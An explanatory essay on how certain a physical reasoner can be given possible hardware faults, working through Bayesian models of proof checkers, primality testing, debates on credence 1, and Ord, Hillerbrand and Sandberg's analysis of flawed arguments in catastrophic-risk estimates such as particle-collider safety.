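# How certain can a physical reasoner be, given that its own hardware may have erred?

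## What does it mean to say that a conclusion is no surer than the computation behind it?

Every reasoner is a physical thing. Mathematicians think with brains, proof-checking programs run on computers, and both brains and computers occasionally miscalculate without any sign of it. Many writers on mathematics, computing and rationality have therefore concluded that nobody should be surer of a conclusion than of the physical process that produced it. David Hume made a similar argument about human faculties in the eighteenth century. Computers make the question more precise, because engineers can count how often a computer goes wrong.

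A woman uses a program to check a formal proof several million lines long, which nobody will ever read, and the program prints "accepted". Suppose, for illustration, that the program has no mistakes and the axioms are true, but that a hardware fault changes the result without warning once in a billion runs. How sure can she be of the theorem? One possible answer is "all but one part in a billion, and no more", but we need to clarify its terms before we can judge whether it is right.

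### Truth, proof and report

The owner sees a word on a screen and wants to know whether the theorem is true. A valid proof connects the two, but she never sees it.

A formal proof is a finite list of formulas in which every line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. If the axioms are true and the rules never lead from truth to falsehood, then the last line is true as well. That step belongs to logic, and no fact about silicon or neurons bears on it. (It does not run backwards. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of arithmetic with a mechanically checkable list of axioms leaves some true statements without a proof.)

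The existence of a proof does not follow logically from a computer's output. Jackson (2017), in *What is a Theorem?*, makes this point about results that mathematicians already accept because of a computer run, such as the four-colour theorem or the primality of 2^43,112,609 − 1. Even if the software and the hardware design are flawless, a material defect, tampering or an electromagnetic pulse can make the device behave differently from its design. People trust the run because computers have been very reliable so far, which is the same kind of reason a physicist has for trusting an instrument. Jackson adds that if someone doubts a particular run, the only remedy is another physical experiment.

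Deutsch, Ekert and Lupacchini (1999), in *Machines, Logic and Quantum Physics*, hold that mathematical truth is independent of the laws of physics but our knowledge of it is not. They also make the stronger claim that a proof is itself a physical process. Deutsch (2012), in *Constructor Theory*, calls the opposite view, that logic alone settles what counts as a proof, the "mathematicians' misconception". Timpson (2004), in *Quantum Information Theory and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics*, criticises the stronger claim and accuses the 1999 paper of confusing the mathematical side of computing with the physical side. The paper's example was the halting problem, the result that no general method can tell of every program whether it will stop. Timpson replies that we learn nothing directly about physics from this result. The owner of the proof checker has the same difficulty whichever side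 is right, because even if proofs are entirely abstract, her evidence that one exists is a physical event.

### Credence, odds and decibels

A reasoner's *credence* in a statement is the probability it assigns to that statement. Its *doubt* is 1 minus its credence, so a credence of 0.99 leaves a doubt of 0.01.

A *conditional probability* is the probability of one thing given that another is true. *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives an example in which someone rolls a die out of sight, and a bell rings with probability 20% if the die shows a one and 10% otherwise. The probability of the bell ringing given a one is 20%, but the probability of a one given that the bell rang is about 29%. Confusing the two is one of the most common mistakes in probability, and the owner of the proof checker can make it too. She wants to know the probability that the theorem is false given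 that her machine accepted it, but the machine's failure rate limits the probability that it accepts the theorem given that the theorem is false.

The quickest way to get the 29% is through *odds*, which are the credence divided by the doubt. A credence of 0.9 is odds of 0.9 to 0.1, or 9 to 1. Before the bell, the odds of a one are 1 to 5. The bell is twice as likely with a one as without, so its sound doubles the odds to 2 to 5, which is a probability of 2/7. Evidence always multiplies the odds by how likely the observation is if the statement is true, divided by how likely it is if the statement is false.

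Adding is easier than multiplying, so one can use *log-odds*, which in decibels are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the odds. A credence of 0.0001 is about −40 decibels. Evidence that favours the statement by 100 to 1 adds 20, giving −20 decibels, a credence of about 0.01. The scale also spreads out probabilities near certainty, which look deceptively close together on the ordinary scale. Going from 0.502 to 0.503 is a change of less than a fiftieth of a decibel, while going from 0.9999 to 0.99999, a smaller step on the ordinary scale, is a change of 10 decibels and needs evidence of 10 to 1. A doubt of one in a billion corresponds to 90 decibels.

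Credence 1 has no finite value on the decibel scale, because its odds are 1 to 0, which is infinite, and so is their logarithm. A reasoner who starts with a finite number of decibels and adds finite amounts will never reach it, however many times they add. To reach credence 1, the reasoner would need a single piece of infinitely strong evidence, meaning an observation that could not occur if the statement were false.

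Mathematics seems to offer that. Jackson's main example is the Miller–Rabin test, a randomised way of finding out whether a large number *n* is prime. The program draws a random number smaller than *n*, does a short calculation with it, and prints either "composite" or "indeterminate". If *n* is prime, every possible draw gives "indeterminate". If *n* is composite, at least three quarters of the draws give "composite". If the program runs without error, the output "composite" is infinitely strong evidence that *n* is composite, because a prime cannot produce it. On the machine from the opening case, a silent error can make a prime produce it in up to one run in a billion. The evidence is then enormous but finite, and is guaranteed to be worth only a factor of about 750 million (three quarters divided by a billionth), or just under 89 decibels.

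The same test shows that doubt from hardware is no different in kind from other doubt. Each "indeterminate" multiplies the odds that *n* is prime by at least 4, so fifteen in a row multiply them by more than a billion. A composite number would pass all fifteen rounds about as rarely as the owner's machine fails. Jackson complains that mathematicians will cite a theorem that rests on a computer's non-random test, but not one that rests on a random test with the same chance of error. Hal Abelson and Gerald Sussman noticed the same habit in their programming textbook, in a passage quoted in Gwern's *On the Unreliability of Programs*. They write that, for very large random numbers, a simpler primality test is less likely to give a wrong answer than cosmic radiation is to make the computer err, and that worrying about the first and not the second is what separates mathematics from engineering.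 Jackson has the better argument about how confident to be in the result, but a mathematician may want more from a proof than confidence, such as steps that a colleague can check line by line.

### Why even 2 + 2 = 4 falls short of certainty

The best-known popular argument against credence 1 is in *Infinite Certainty* (2008) by Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence. He guesses that 2 + 2 = 4 is always and exactly true, but argues that nobody's belief in it can be completely certain, because a brain holds that belief and reached it through evidence. His earlier essay, *How to Convince Me That 2 + 2 = 3* (2007), describes what contrary evidence would look like. He imagines putting two earplugs next to two others and finding three on the table, though none has vanished, and also getting three when he pictures the sum in his head. Someone in that position would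 conclude that his memory of 2 + 2 = 4 was wrong. Since a brain could in principle end up in that state, and neurologists have recorded stranger disorders, some doubt has to remain now.

Yudkowsky uses calibration to test how certain a reasoner can be. A reasoner is well calibrated if the statements he holds with credence 99% turn out true 99 times in 100. So to claim a credence of 99.99% is to claim that one could make 10,000 independent statements, each held just as firmly, and be wrong about once. Yudkowsky thinks this may be possible for statements like 2 + 2 = 4, but doubts it for statements like "53 is a prime number". For a credence of 99.9999%, one would have to make a million such statements, which would take about a year at one every 20 seconds for 16 hours a day. Yudkowsky says a trillion would take a hundred human lifetimes, but at that pace they would take about 950,000 years.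 He also quotes Rafal Smigrodzki's remark that the practical drawback of credence 1 is that whoever adopts it can never take it back, since no later evidence will change infinite odds.

Hallquist (2013), in *Yes, Virginia, You Can Be 99.99% (Or More!) Certain That 53 Is Prime*, accepts the conclusion but disputes the test. Checking that 53 is prime only requires trying to divide it by 2, 3, 5 and 7, which takes a few seconds, and Hallquist sees no reason why a careful person should not be well over 99.99% certain of the result. A calibrated person with 10,000 beliefs held at 99.99% will be wrong about once, but a person with one such belief need not be able to produce 9,999 more. Hallquist retells a story about a man who agreed to pay $100 if 7 was not prime, then made the same bet on 11, 13 and further numbers until he said yes to 51, which is 3 times 17. The man had grown careless by 51,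 which is no evidence against his belief about 7. Hallquist also cites two statements by Yudkowsky. The first was that a device with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world would alarm him more than the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. The second was that he could not make a million statements as safe as "the collider will not destroy the world" with only one error. Under the test, these statements contradict each other, as Yudkowsky admitted.

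Hallquist is right that, for people, a list of 10,000 statements mostly measures how long they can stay attentive. Computers suit the test much better, because a program can run the same check 10,000 times without losing attention, and we can count its wrong answers. "One silent error in a billion runs" is a frequency in a way that "99.99% sure that 53 is prime" is not. Both writers rule out credence 1.

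### Faults, bugs and false premises

So far we have assumed that the owner's program is perfect and her axioms are true. In practice, neither is guaranteed, and people who say that "the computation" may have gone wrong often mean very different errors.

Gwern lists ways in which one of the simplest possible lines of code, a check that x + x equals 2x, can fail. Some of them are *faults*, in which the physical machine departs from the computation that the program prescribes. For example, a cosmic ray flips a bit, or a processor core sometimes adds incorrectly. For several years, builds of Gwern's website occasionally crashed in old, apparently correct code because of a bad memory chip. A crash is easy to notice, but a *silent error* is a fault that changes the result without raising an alarm. Silent errors are the faults that threaten the owner of the proof checker.

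Most items on the list are *bugs* rather than hardware faults, meaning that the machine follows its instructions but the instructions are wrong. The number may be too large for its storage format, or the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, may remove the check as an optimisation. Running the same program on a second computer with sound hardware will reproduce the error.

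Even a perfect program on perfect hardware can reach a false conclusion if it starts from a *false premise*. Alexander (2010), in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, imagines an election model that gives the incumbent a better than 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. With no other information, Alexander would be significantly less confident than the model's figure. The arithmetic may be faultless, but the model rests on assumptions about polls and voters that nobody is that sure of. In a mathematical proof, the corresponding risk is a false axiom or a formal statement that does not match what its author meant.

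Alan Turing's 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* distinguishes "errors of functioning", in which a mechanical or electrical fault makes the machine behave differently from how it was designed to, from "errors of conclusion", in which its output is false. A machine that works exactly as designed can still make an error of conclusion, such as printing "0 = 1". The abstract machines of philosophy and mathematics cannot make errors of functioning, because they are defined as free of them.

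The philosopher James Fetzer (1988) argued in *Program verification* that one can prove things about algorithms, which are logical structures, but not about programs, which cause events in a machine. He also argued that a completely reliable guarantee of how a program will perform is impossible even in theory. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, replies that this is only a problem for people who think a proof makes testing unnecessary. Every mathematical model of a physical thing, including Newton's, leaves something out, and engineers deal with the omissions separately, for example by testing for overheating. The reply seems sound. A proof that a program is correct removes doubt about bugs in whatever the proof covers, but it does not reduce doubt about hardware faults.

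### The claim in its strong form

Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, writes that trust in a formal proof is only as strong as trust in the verifier that checked it. That verifier needs its own verifier, and so on without end, so a 100% guarantee is never reached. Pelc (2014), in *Why Do We Believe Theorems?*, lists five things a reader must trust to believe a machine-checked theorem: the axioms, the rules of inference, the checking program, the hardware, and the honesty of the assistant who passes on the result. Pelc says that belief in the theorem is only as strong as the weakest of these. Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* describes a program that rewrites itself once it has proved the rewrite useful. He remarks there that no theorem is certain on real, error-prone hardware.

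These passages contain two claims of very different strength. The modest one is that credence should stay below 1, which is all that Schmidhuber's remark and Yudkowsky's argument require. The strong one sets a number, and as a slogan it runs "never trust a conclusion more than the computation". Written out:

credence in the conclusion ≤ credence that the computation ran correctly

If a conclusion can never be surer than the computation behind it, the owner of the proof checker can never reduce her doubt about the theorem below one in a billion on this machine. There are two reasons to suspect that this rule may not always hold. A faulty checker can still accept a true theorem, so a fault would not make the theorem false. She may also have had good reasons to believe the theorem before she ran the checker.

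## What limit on certainty actually follows?

Both suspicions about the rule are correct, as a short probability calculation confirms. Let S stand for "the statement is true", F for "a fault occurred during the run" and V for "the checker accepted". P(S|V), the probability of S given V, is the credence that the owner of the proof checker should have in her theorem after reading "accepted".

Either the run had a fault or it did not. Her credence is the average of what she would believe in each case, weighted by how probable each case is now that she has seen the verdict:

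P(S|V) = P(not F|V) × P(S|not F,V) + P(F|V) × P(S|F,V)

That much holds for any machine. In the opening case the program has no mistakes and the axioms are true, so a fault-free run never accepts a falsehood. P(S|not F,V) is therefore 1, and the equation shortens to

P(S|V) = P(not F|V) + P(F|V) × P(S|F,V)

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) splits the probability of a catastrophe in the same way, according to whether the argument behind the estimate is sound.

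### The floor and the true ceiling

The last term in the short equation cannot be negative, so

P(S|V) ≥ P(not F|V)

The owner's credence in the theorem must be at least as high as her credence that the run was fault-free, so the slogan, taken as a general law, has the inequality backwards.

This is an instance of a theorem about deductive arguments in general. In 1975 Adams and Levine defined the uncertainty of a statement as the probability that it is false (the same quantity as doubt here). They noted that the uncertainty of a validly drawn conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of the premises. The owner reasons from three premises: the checker accepted, no fault occurred, and fault-free runs accept only truths. If her doubt that no fault occurred is one in a billion and she is sure of the other two premises, her doubt about the theorem is at most one in a billion. It may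 well be less. For example, a prediction of rain in London on 3 March implies that it will rain there at some time in March, which is far more likely.

The bound weakens as the number of premises grows, which is why Adams and Levine stress arguments with many premises. In a lottery with a million tickets and one winner, it is almost certain that any given ticket will lose. But the million statements that each ticket will lose together imply that no ticket will win, which is false. A proof with a million steps, each with a small chance of error, could have the same problem.

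To find the upper limit, subtract both sides of the short equation from 1. What remains is the owner's doubt:

P(not S|V) = P(F|V) × P(not S|F,V)

Her credence is therefore exactly 1 − P(F|V) × P(not S|F,V), and this is the true ceiling. She is wrong only if the run was faulty and the theorem is false, but the slogan includes only the first condition. The slogan is approximately right when P(S|F,V) is near zero, meaning that nearly everything a faulty run accepts is false.

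That condition often fails for proofs that people write and check. Gwern's *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* separates mistaken proofs of true theorems from mistaken proofs of false ones, and only the second kind leaves anyone believing a falsehood. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) gives an example of the second kind. In 2007 Boldyreva and colleagues published a new kind of digital signature with a four-page proof that it was secure. Two years later Hwang and colleagues showed that an attacker could easily break it and that the proof contained an error nobody had noticed.

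*Devlin on incorrect proofs* (Stein, 2003) quotes a question from a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics about whether any theoretical results limit the confidence that automated proof checking can provide, perhaps depending on the length of the proof. The ceiling formula is one such result, but two people who read the same verdict from the same machine can have different ceilings, because P(not S|F,V) depends on what each person already knew about the statement.

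### A worked model

To get numbers, we need to say how likely each kind of run is. Suppose that:

- before the run, the owner gives the statement a credence of p;
- a fault occurs with probability ε, whether or not the statement is true;
- a faulty run prints "accepted" with probability a, again whether or not the statement is true;
- a fault-free run accepts every true statement and rejects every false one.

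If the statement is true, the checker accepts it in every fault-free run and in a fraction a of the faulty ones, so the probability of acceptance is 1 − ε + εa. If the statement is false, only a faulty run can accept it, and the probability is εa. The verdict multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two:

posterior odds = p/(1−p) × (1−ε+εa)/(εa)

If ε = 10^-9 and a = 10^-3, the ratio is almost exactly 10^12, so an acceptance provides 120 decibels of evidence. Here ε covers every fault, whereas the opening case counted only faults that change the result. With this value of a, 999 in 1,000 faults end in something other than "accepted", such as a crash, a garbled output or a rejection.

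Suppose first that the owner had no idea whether the statement was true, so p = 0.5. Imagine a trillion runs on true statements and a trillion on false ones. The checker accepts all but about a thousand of the true statements. About a thousand of the runs on false statements are faulty, and one of these prints "accepted". One acceptance in a trillion is wrong, so the owner's doubt after an acceptance is about 10^-12, a thousand times smaller than the fault rate.

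Now suppose a program generates the statements by mechanical guessing, and only one in a million is true. For every trillion false statements there are about a million true ones. The checker accepts practically all the true ones and, as before, one of the false ones. One acceptance in a million is wrong, so although the machine is the same, the doubt is about 10^-6, a thousand times larger than the fault rate.

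| Credence before the run (p) | Doubt about the statement after "accepted" | Probability of a fault after "accepted" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | about 10^-14 | about 10^-12 |
| 0.5 | about 10^-12 | about 2 × 10^-12 |
| 0.001 | about 10^-9 | about 10^-9 |
| 10^-6 | about 10^-6 | about 10^-6 |
| 10^-12 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

The doubt equals the fault rate when the prior p is about the same as a, which here is one in a thousand. If p is higher, the owner may be surer of the theorem than she was before the run that her machine would work, and if p is lower, she should be less sure. In the last row, the statement was so improbable that even 120 decibels of evidence raise it only to an even chance.

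In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann develop a more general version of this model for scientific experiments. Their instrument is either fully reliable or no better than a randomiser, which gives a positive report with a fixed probability whatever the facts are. It can test a consequence of the hypothesis instead of the hypothesis itself. In their numerical example, the hypothesis has a prior of 1/2, the instrument has an even chance of being reliable, and a randomiser reports positively half the time. The instrument tests for a consequence that has a probability of 3/4 if the hypothesis is true and 1/4 if it is false. A positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis to 5/8, while the probability that the instrument is reliable stays at 1/2. A scientist who followed the slogan would have to ignore the report and keep the probability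 of the hypothesis at 1/2.

The model's assumptions matter. Bovens and Hartmann also start by assuming that reliability is independent of the hypothesis, and they say this is plausible only if the reasons for trusting the instrument have nothing to do with the hypothesis. Independence could fail for the owner if purported proofs of false statements tended to be longer, since errors are more likely in a longer run. A real checker will also reject a broken proof of a true theorem, which makes acceptance somewhat less likely for true statements and therefore slightly weaker evidence.

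### Why doubt and the fault rate come apart

The owner usually has other evidence for the statement, which enters through the prior p. Tests for prime numbers show how much this matters, because mathematicians know how common primes are. Near a large number *n*, roughly one number in ln *n* is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. A composite number passes *t* Miller–Rabin rounds with probability at most 1/4^*t*. *Lectures notes on number theory for computer science* (2026) gives the bound on the probability that a randomly chosen number is composite after passing them, (ln *n* − 1)/4^*t*. The factor ln *n* − 1 is the prior odds against *n* being prime.

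After only a few rounds of testing, correcting for how rare primes are greatly changes the answer. Passing four rounds multiplies the odds that a number is prime by at least 256, yet *Finding Large Primes* (2017) calculates that this justifies only 32% confidence that a random number is prime if the pool it came from still includes the obvious composites. That figure fits a pool in which about one number in 550 is prime. The 32% is a worst case, because most composites fail far more often than the guaranteed three rounds in four.

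*Few faults end in a clean acceptance*, and the factor a measures how few. A formal proof has to fit together line by line, so random damage normally produces a mismatch and a rejection. But the size of a depends on the program. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) found that the machine code instructions for reporting "composite" and "prime" in a simple primality test differed by a single bit. If a cosmic ray flips that bit, the program will call every odd number prime, so for this fault a = 1.

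Gunn and colleagues use error rates from Google's data centres to estimate that the chance of such a flip is about 2.6 × 10^-13 over a month in ordinary memory without error correction. Users of cryptography often want the probability of accepting a composite number to be at most 2^-128, about 3 × 10^-39, and they repeat the random test until the calculated probability is that low. But repeating the test doesn't help if the program is damaged, so the rate of false acceptance never falls below the fault rate. About one in a thousand random numbers of the size Gunn and colleagues consider is prime, so the probability that a number is composite after it passes many rounds is still about 2.6 × 10^-10, a thousand times the fault rate.

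If an opponent supplies the number, the owner can no longer use the frequency of primes as her prior. Gunn and colleagues say she should then assume the number is composite and ask only how likely the machine is to accept it. In the model, this means looking at εa alone.

Cook (2010), in *probability a number is prime*, asks whether anyone should believe a reported error chance of one in 10^50 for a 200-digit number. Nobody should if the test ran on the owner's machine, which accepts a composite as prime at least once in 10^12 runs. Only about one 200-digit number in 460 is prime, so with no other evidence, the chance that an accepted number is composite is at least about 5 × 10^-10, roughly 10^40 times the reported figure.

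Finally, the verdict is evidence about whether the machine had a fault. The fault rate ε is the probability of a fault before the run, but the ceiling formula uses P(F|V), the probability given the verdict. With p = 0.5, an "accepted" verdict lowers the probability of a fault from 10^-9 to about 2 × 10^-12, because faulty runs rarely print "accepted" and fault-free runs do so half the time. With p = 10^-6, the same verdict raises it a thousandfold, because fault-free runs then print "accepted" even more rarely than faulty ones. Similarly, a reading of 60 degrees in a living room makes it more likely that the thermometer is broken.

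The size of this update depends on how often faulty runs accept true statements. Many faults are harmless, such as a bit flip in a line the checker has already finished with. Suppose nine faulty runs in ten still accept a true statement, while one in a thousand accepts a false one. With p = 0.5, the probability that the run was faulty, given the verdict, is about 9 × 10^-10, hardly lower than before the run. The doubt about the theorem is still 10^-12, because nearly all these faults leave the verdict correct. Even after the verdict, the owner's doubt about the theorem in this version is about 900 times smaller than her doubt about the run.

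She therefore most needs to know how often her machine accepts something false. Its overall fault rate is only an upper limit on that number, which can be much lower.

### Would a proof make a near-certainty more certain?

Nobody has proved that e + π is irrational (not a ratio of two whole numbers). The computer scientist Aaronson (2018) wrote in the comments on his blog post *Incompleteness ex machina* that he was perhaps 99.99999% confident that it is. He added that a proof would not make him much more confident, because it might contain an undiscovered error.

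Suppose a proof appears, and after reading it Aaronson gives it one chance in a thousand of containing a fatal mistake. A proof that is very probably correct is no reason to believe its conclusion less, but the slogan would wrongly limit his credence to 99.9%, making him ten thousand times more doubtful than he was without the proof. If a flawed proof would be no evidence either way about e + π, then P(not S|F,V) is his old doubt of 10^-7. His new doubt is a thousandth of that, or 10^-10.

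Aaronson is right that his credence would barely move on the ordinary probability scale, where even a perfect proof could add at most one part in ten million. In decibels, the proof would still add 30, as much as it would for someone who began undecided. The gain on the ordinary scale is small because he had almost no doubt left to remove, not because the proof might contain an error.

Joshua Zelinsky, a reader who works closer to the problem, asked why Aaronson was so confident that e + π is irrational, since nothing terrible would happen to mathematics if it were rational. Zelinsky put his own confidence at perhaps 99%. Aaronson replied that at most one of the numbers e + π, e + 2π, e + 3π and so on can be rational, because the difference between any two is a multiple of π, which is irrational. He saw no reason why e + π should be the exception. Zelinsky thought this was a strong argument.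 Aaronson nevertheless lowered his starting figure to 99.99%, using Yudkowsky's test, because he expected to get at least one of 10,000 equally obvious questions wrong.

With the lower figure, the same imagined proof would reduce Aaronson's doubt from 10^-4 to 10^-7, his original estimate without any proof. Zelinsky, starting from 99% confidence, would end with a doubt of 10^-5. Zelinsky's doubt would still be a hundred times Aaronson's, even though both had read the same proof and given it the same chance of being wrong.

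### Is credence 1 still out of reach?

The strong claim fails as a general law, but the modest claim that no finite computation justifies a credence of exactly 1 holds. Shipman (1997), in *Conclusion on Conclusiveness*, accepts the modest claim but notes that mathematicians can still make the probability of error negligible.

In the ceiling formula, the owner's doubt is P(F|V) × P(not S|F,V), which is zero only if one of the factors is zero. The modest claim therefore rests on two assumptions, that P(F|V) is above zero and that P(not S|F,V) is above zero.

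One assumption is that, after seeing the verdict, she still gives some probability to a fault. This is easy to accept, because whether a bit flipped in a particular computer is an ordinary question of fact, and no observation she could make would rule it out completely. Philosophers call the requirement to give every possibility some probability *regularity*, and it is much less controversial for facts about machines than for truths of logic.

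The other assumption is that she was not already certain of the theorem. If p = 1, then P(not S|F,V) is zero and no fault, however likely, creates any doubt. This assumption is harder to defend, because the usual laws of probability require credence 1 in every logical truth, including any theorem that follows from logic alone. A reasoner who obeyed them perfectly would already have credence 1 and would not need the computer. The modest claim is that, for reasoners who have to run a computation to find out whether a theorem is true, a finite computation on hardware with some chance of a false acceptance cannot raise a credence from below 1 to exactly 1.

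Ignoring the claim can cause practical difficulties. Suppose the owner is completely certain of both the theorem and her machine, and the machine then prints "rejected". She had given this outcome probability zero, so updating on it would mean dividing zero by zero, and the laws of probability do not determine what she should believe next. *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities* mentions this breakdown as one reason to exclude 0 and 1 from probability altogether. Yudkowsky admits that mathematicians would then have to find new derivations for results that rely on the probabilities of all possibilities adding up to 1. The modest claim does not require excluding 0 and 1, because the owner can be certain that her theorem is either true or false and still be uncertain which.

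Even a perfect machine would not bring her to credence 1. The derivation takes V as given, which assumes she knows for certain that the checker accepted, but she has only her reading or memory of a word on a screen. *Infinite Certainty* raises the same kind of doubt about 2 + 2 = 4. If she misreads "rejected" as "accepted" once in a million times, and p = 0.5, her doubt about the theorem is about 10^-6. Nearly all of it comes from her reading of the screen, since the hardware in the worked model adds only about a millionth as much.

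## What did Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg show about very small risks?

The owner of the proof checker could assume that a fault-free run never accepts a falsehood, so her only reason to doubt the theorem was that a fault might have occurred. Someone who reads a scientific report on a possible catastrophe has two sources of doubt, because even a sound argument usually leaves some chance of disaster, and the argument itself may be unsound. In *Probing the Improbable*, Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute worked out what this means when the reported chance is extremely small. They wrote the paper in 2008, while physicists near Geneva were preparing to start the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), and published the journal version in 2010.

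### Why one in a billion can mean one in a million

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Let X stand for "the catastrophe occurs" and A for "the report's argument is sound". Ord and colleagues point out that the one in a billion is P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. The reader wants P(X), which also depends on what happens if the argument is wrong:

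P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The report's writers cannot fully close this gap themselves. They can allow for a mistake in one part of their argument by giving a second argument for the same point. To allow for a mistake in the argument as a whole, they would need a further argument about that argument.

In the paper's example the report looks very solid. The reader gives it one chance in a thousand of being flawed, and thinks that even then a catastrophe would be highly unlikely, again one in a thousand. So

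P(X) = 10^-9 × 0.999 + 10^-3 × 10^-3 ≈ 1.001 × 10^-6

This is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 that the argument had been flawed.

Claiming that the catastrophe is impossible sets P(X|A) to zero, which removes only the first term. With the same figures, the reader should still give the catastrophe a probability of one in a million.

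The correction matters only when the reported probability is tiny and the stakes are huge. If the reported probability had been 10%, the same two figures would have moved the reader's estimate only to 9.99%. An extra one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths amounts to a thousand expected deaths, but the same increase in the chance of a house fire is too small to worry about.

### Theory, model and calculation

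Risk analysts usually distinguish uncertainty about a model from uncertainty about its inputs. Ord and colleagues find this distinction too coarse because it leaves out mistaken background theories and calculation errors. They call an argument sound if its theory is adequate (T), its model is adequate (M) and its calculations are correct (C). "Adequate" means accurate enough for the question at hand. Newton's mechanics, though not strictly true, is adequate for most purposes, but not for the orbits of electrons.

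Take an astronomer who wants to know whether an asteroid will hit the Earth. She gets her account of gravity from Newton or Einstein, which is the theory. She decides which bodies to include and what positions, speeds and masses to give them, which is the model. Then she calculates the paths. The probability that all of this is in order is

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

Strictly, the last factor should be P(C|M,T), the probability that the calculations are correct given an adequate model and theory. Ord and colleagues drop the condition because whether arithmetic is correct doesn't depend on what it is about. This may be wrong, because a team in a hurry may both choose a poor model and make slips. But the assumption makes little difference. If theory, model and calculation each fail 1% of the time, the argument fails about 3% of the time when the failures are independent and 1% of the time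 when they always occur together. This factor of three is small compared with the factor of a thousand in the example.

Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth is an example of a failed theory. He calculated an age of 20 to 40 million years from the Earth's temperature and the rate at which it loses heat. Nobody then knew of radioactive decay, which heats the Earth from within, so the physics he used left it out. If a geologist left it out today, the fault would be in the model rather than the theory.

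The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test, on 1 March 1954, were expert physicists who knew the stakes and had the theory they needed, but their model was wrong. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out the reactions of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

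The paper's examples of calculation errors include a flaw in Intel's 1993 Pentium processor, which made 3 to 5 million chips get certain divisions wrong. This hardware fault was in the design, so repeating the division on another Pentium of the same kind would have given the same wrong answer. Most of the paper's other calculation errors were made by people. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric, and a standard search routine in the Java programming language contained a bug for nine years that appeared only with very large lists.

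### How often do arguments fail?

Ord and colleagues first used retraction rates to estimate P(not A). Cokol and colleagues found in 2007 that journals in MEDLINE, a large database of biomedical research, had retracted 6.3 of every 100,000 articles. They estimated that the rate would be between 0.001 and 0.01 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Of the retractions between 1982 and 2002, 62% followed honest mistakes rather than misconduct. Ord and colleagues treat the adjusted rate as a minimum, because a journal retracts a paper only when somebody notices a serious flaw. They acknowledge, however, that physics may be less prone to error than medicine.

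Ord and colleagues found no direct statistics on arithmetic slips, so they used hospital records instead. Across several studies, a median of about 5% of drug administrations involved some error, and 15–40% of those errors concerned the dose, which gives a dose-error rate of 1–2%. People who calculate risks are probably better at arithmetic than hospital staff and have more time to check, but Ord and colleagues doubted that they were many orders of magnitude better. They took one mistake per thousand simple calculations as a reasonable guess. They also cited a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results were wrong, mostly because of rounding and copying errors.

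This evidence supports the claim that the chance of a serious flaw in a long technical paper is far greater than one in a billion, which is all the argument needs. It doesn't measure how often physics safety reports reach false conclusions. Rounding errors usually don't change a paper's conclusion, and the error rate of a nurse on a night shift is a poor estimate of the error rate of a physicist with months to revise.

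The data are also old, from between 1998 and 2008, but people still use them. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, a study of how courts should handle dangerous experiments, used two of these figures from the paper to suggest that the LHC's safety assessment had a one in 10 or one in 100 chance of error. Johnson changed 11% of statistical *results* to one in 10 *articles*, which is a different quantity because an article usually contains several results.

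Hardware error is a small part of the problem compared with human error. In the opening case, a silent hardware error happens once in a billion runs, a million times less often than Ord and colleagues expect a person to make a mistake in a simple calculation. If a risk report has one chance in a thousand of being unsound and rests on one such run, a perfect computer would lower that chance by about one part in a million. Hardware faults matter more to the owner of the proof checker because her program does the steps where people would make mistakes.

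### A bound of two in a billion

The paper's main test case is the safety of particle accelerators. Before the LHC, people worried about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven. Physicists had speculated that a collision might produce a *strangelet*, a clump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the ordinary kinds. If strangelets were stable and negatively charged, one might attract atomic nuclei and convert them into more strange matter until it had converted the whole Earth.

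In 1999 Dar, De Rújula and Heinz used astronomy to set a limit on this risk. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, sometimes collide with each other. If these collisions made dangerous strangelets, magnetic fields in the galaxy would slow the strangelets down, and newly forming stars would absorb them and explode. Astronomers know roughly how often stars explode, so these collisions cannot make many dangerous strangelets. The three physicists concluded that the risk was below 2 × 10^-9 per year that RHIC ran.

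Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in this reasoning. If each step had even a 10^-4 chance of containing a mistake, the whole would have about a 0.3% chance, which is 1.5 million times the stated limit. A mistake in the reasoning would not necessarily mean a disaster, but the flaw term would exceed 2 × 10^-9 if the probability of disaster given a mistake were more than about 7 in 10 million. Anyone who uses the published limit as it stands must therefore believe that this probability is no higher than that.

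In 2005 Tegmark and Bostrom found a gap in the safety case on which RHIC had by then run for five years. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, and the safety case had not allowed for this. Even if such disasters often destroyed planets, everyone alive to consider the question would be on a planet that had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this with estimates of when planets formed. If such disasters were common, most observers would live early in the history of the universe, before a disaster reached them, but the Earth formed fairly late. Their corrected limit was 10^-12 a year, about 2,000 times lower than the earlier one.

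Ord and colleagues present this as a demonstrated flaw in a pivotal argument, and they are right. The case also supports the other side, because the conclusion survived the correction. P(X|not A) is the probability of a disaster given that the argument is flawed, and this is one example in which the argument was flawed but the collider was safe.

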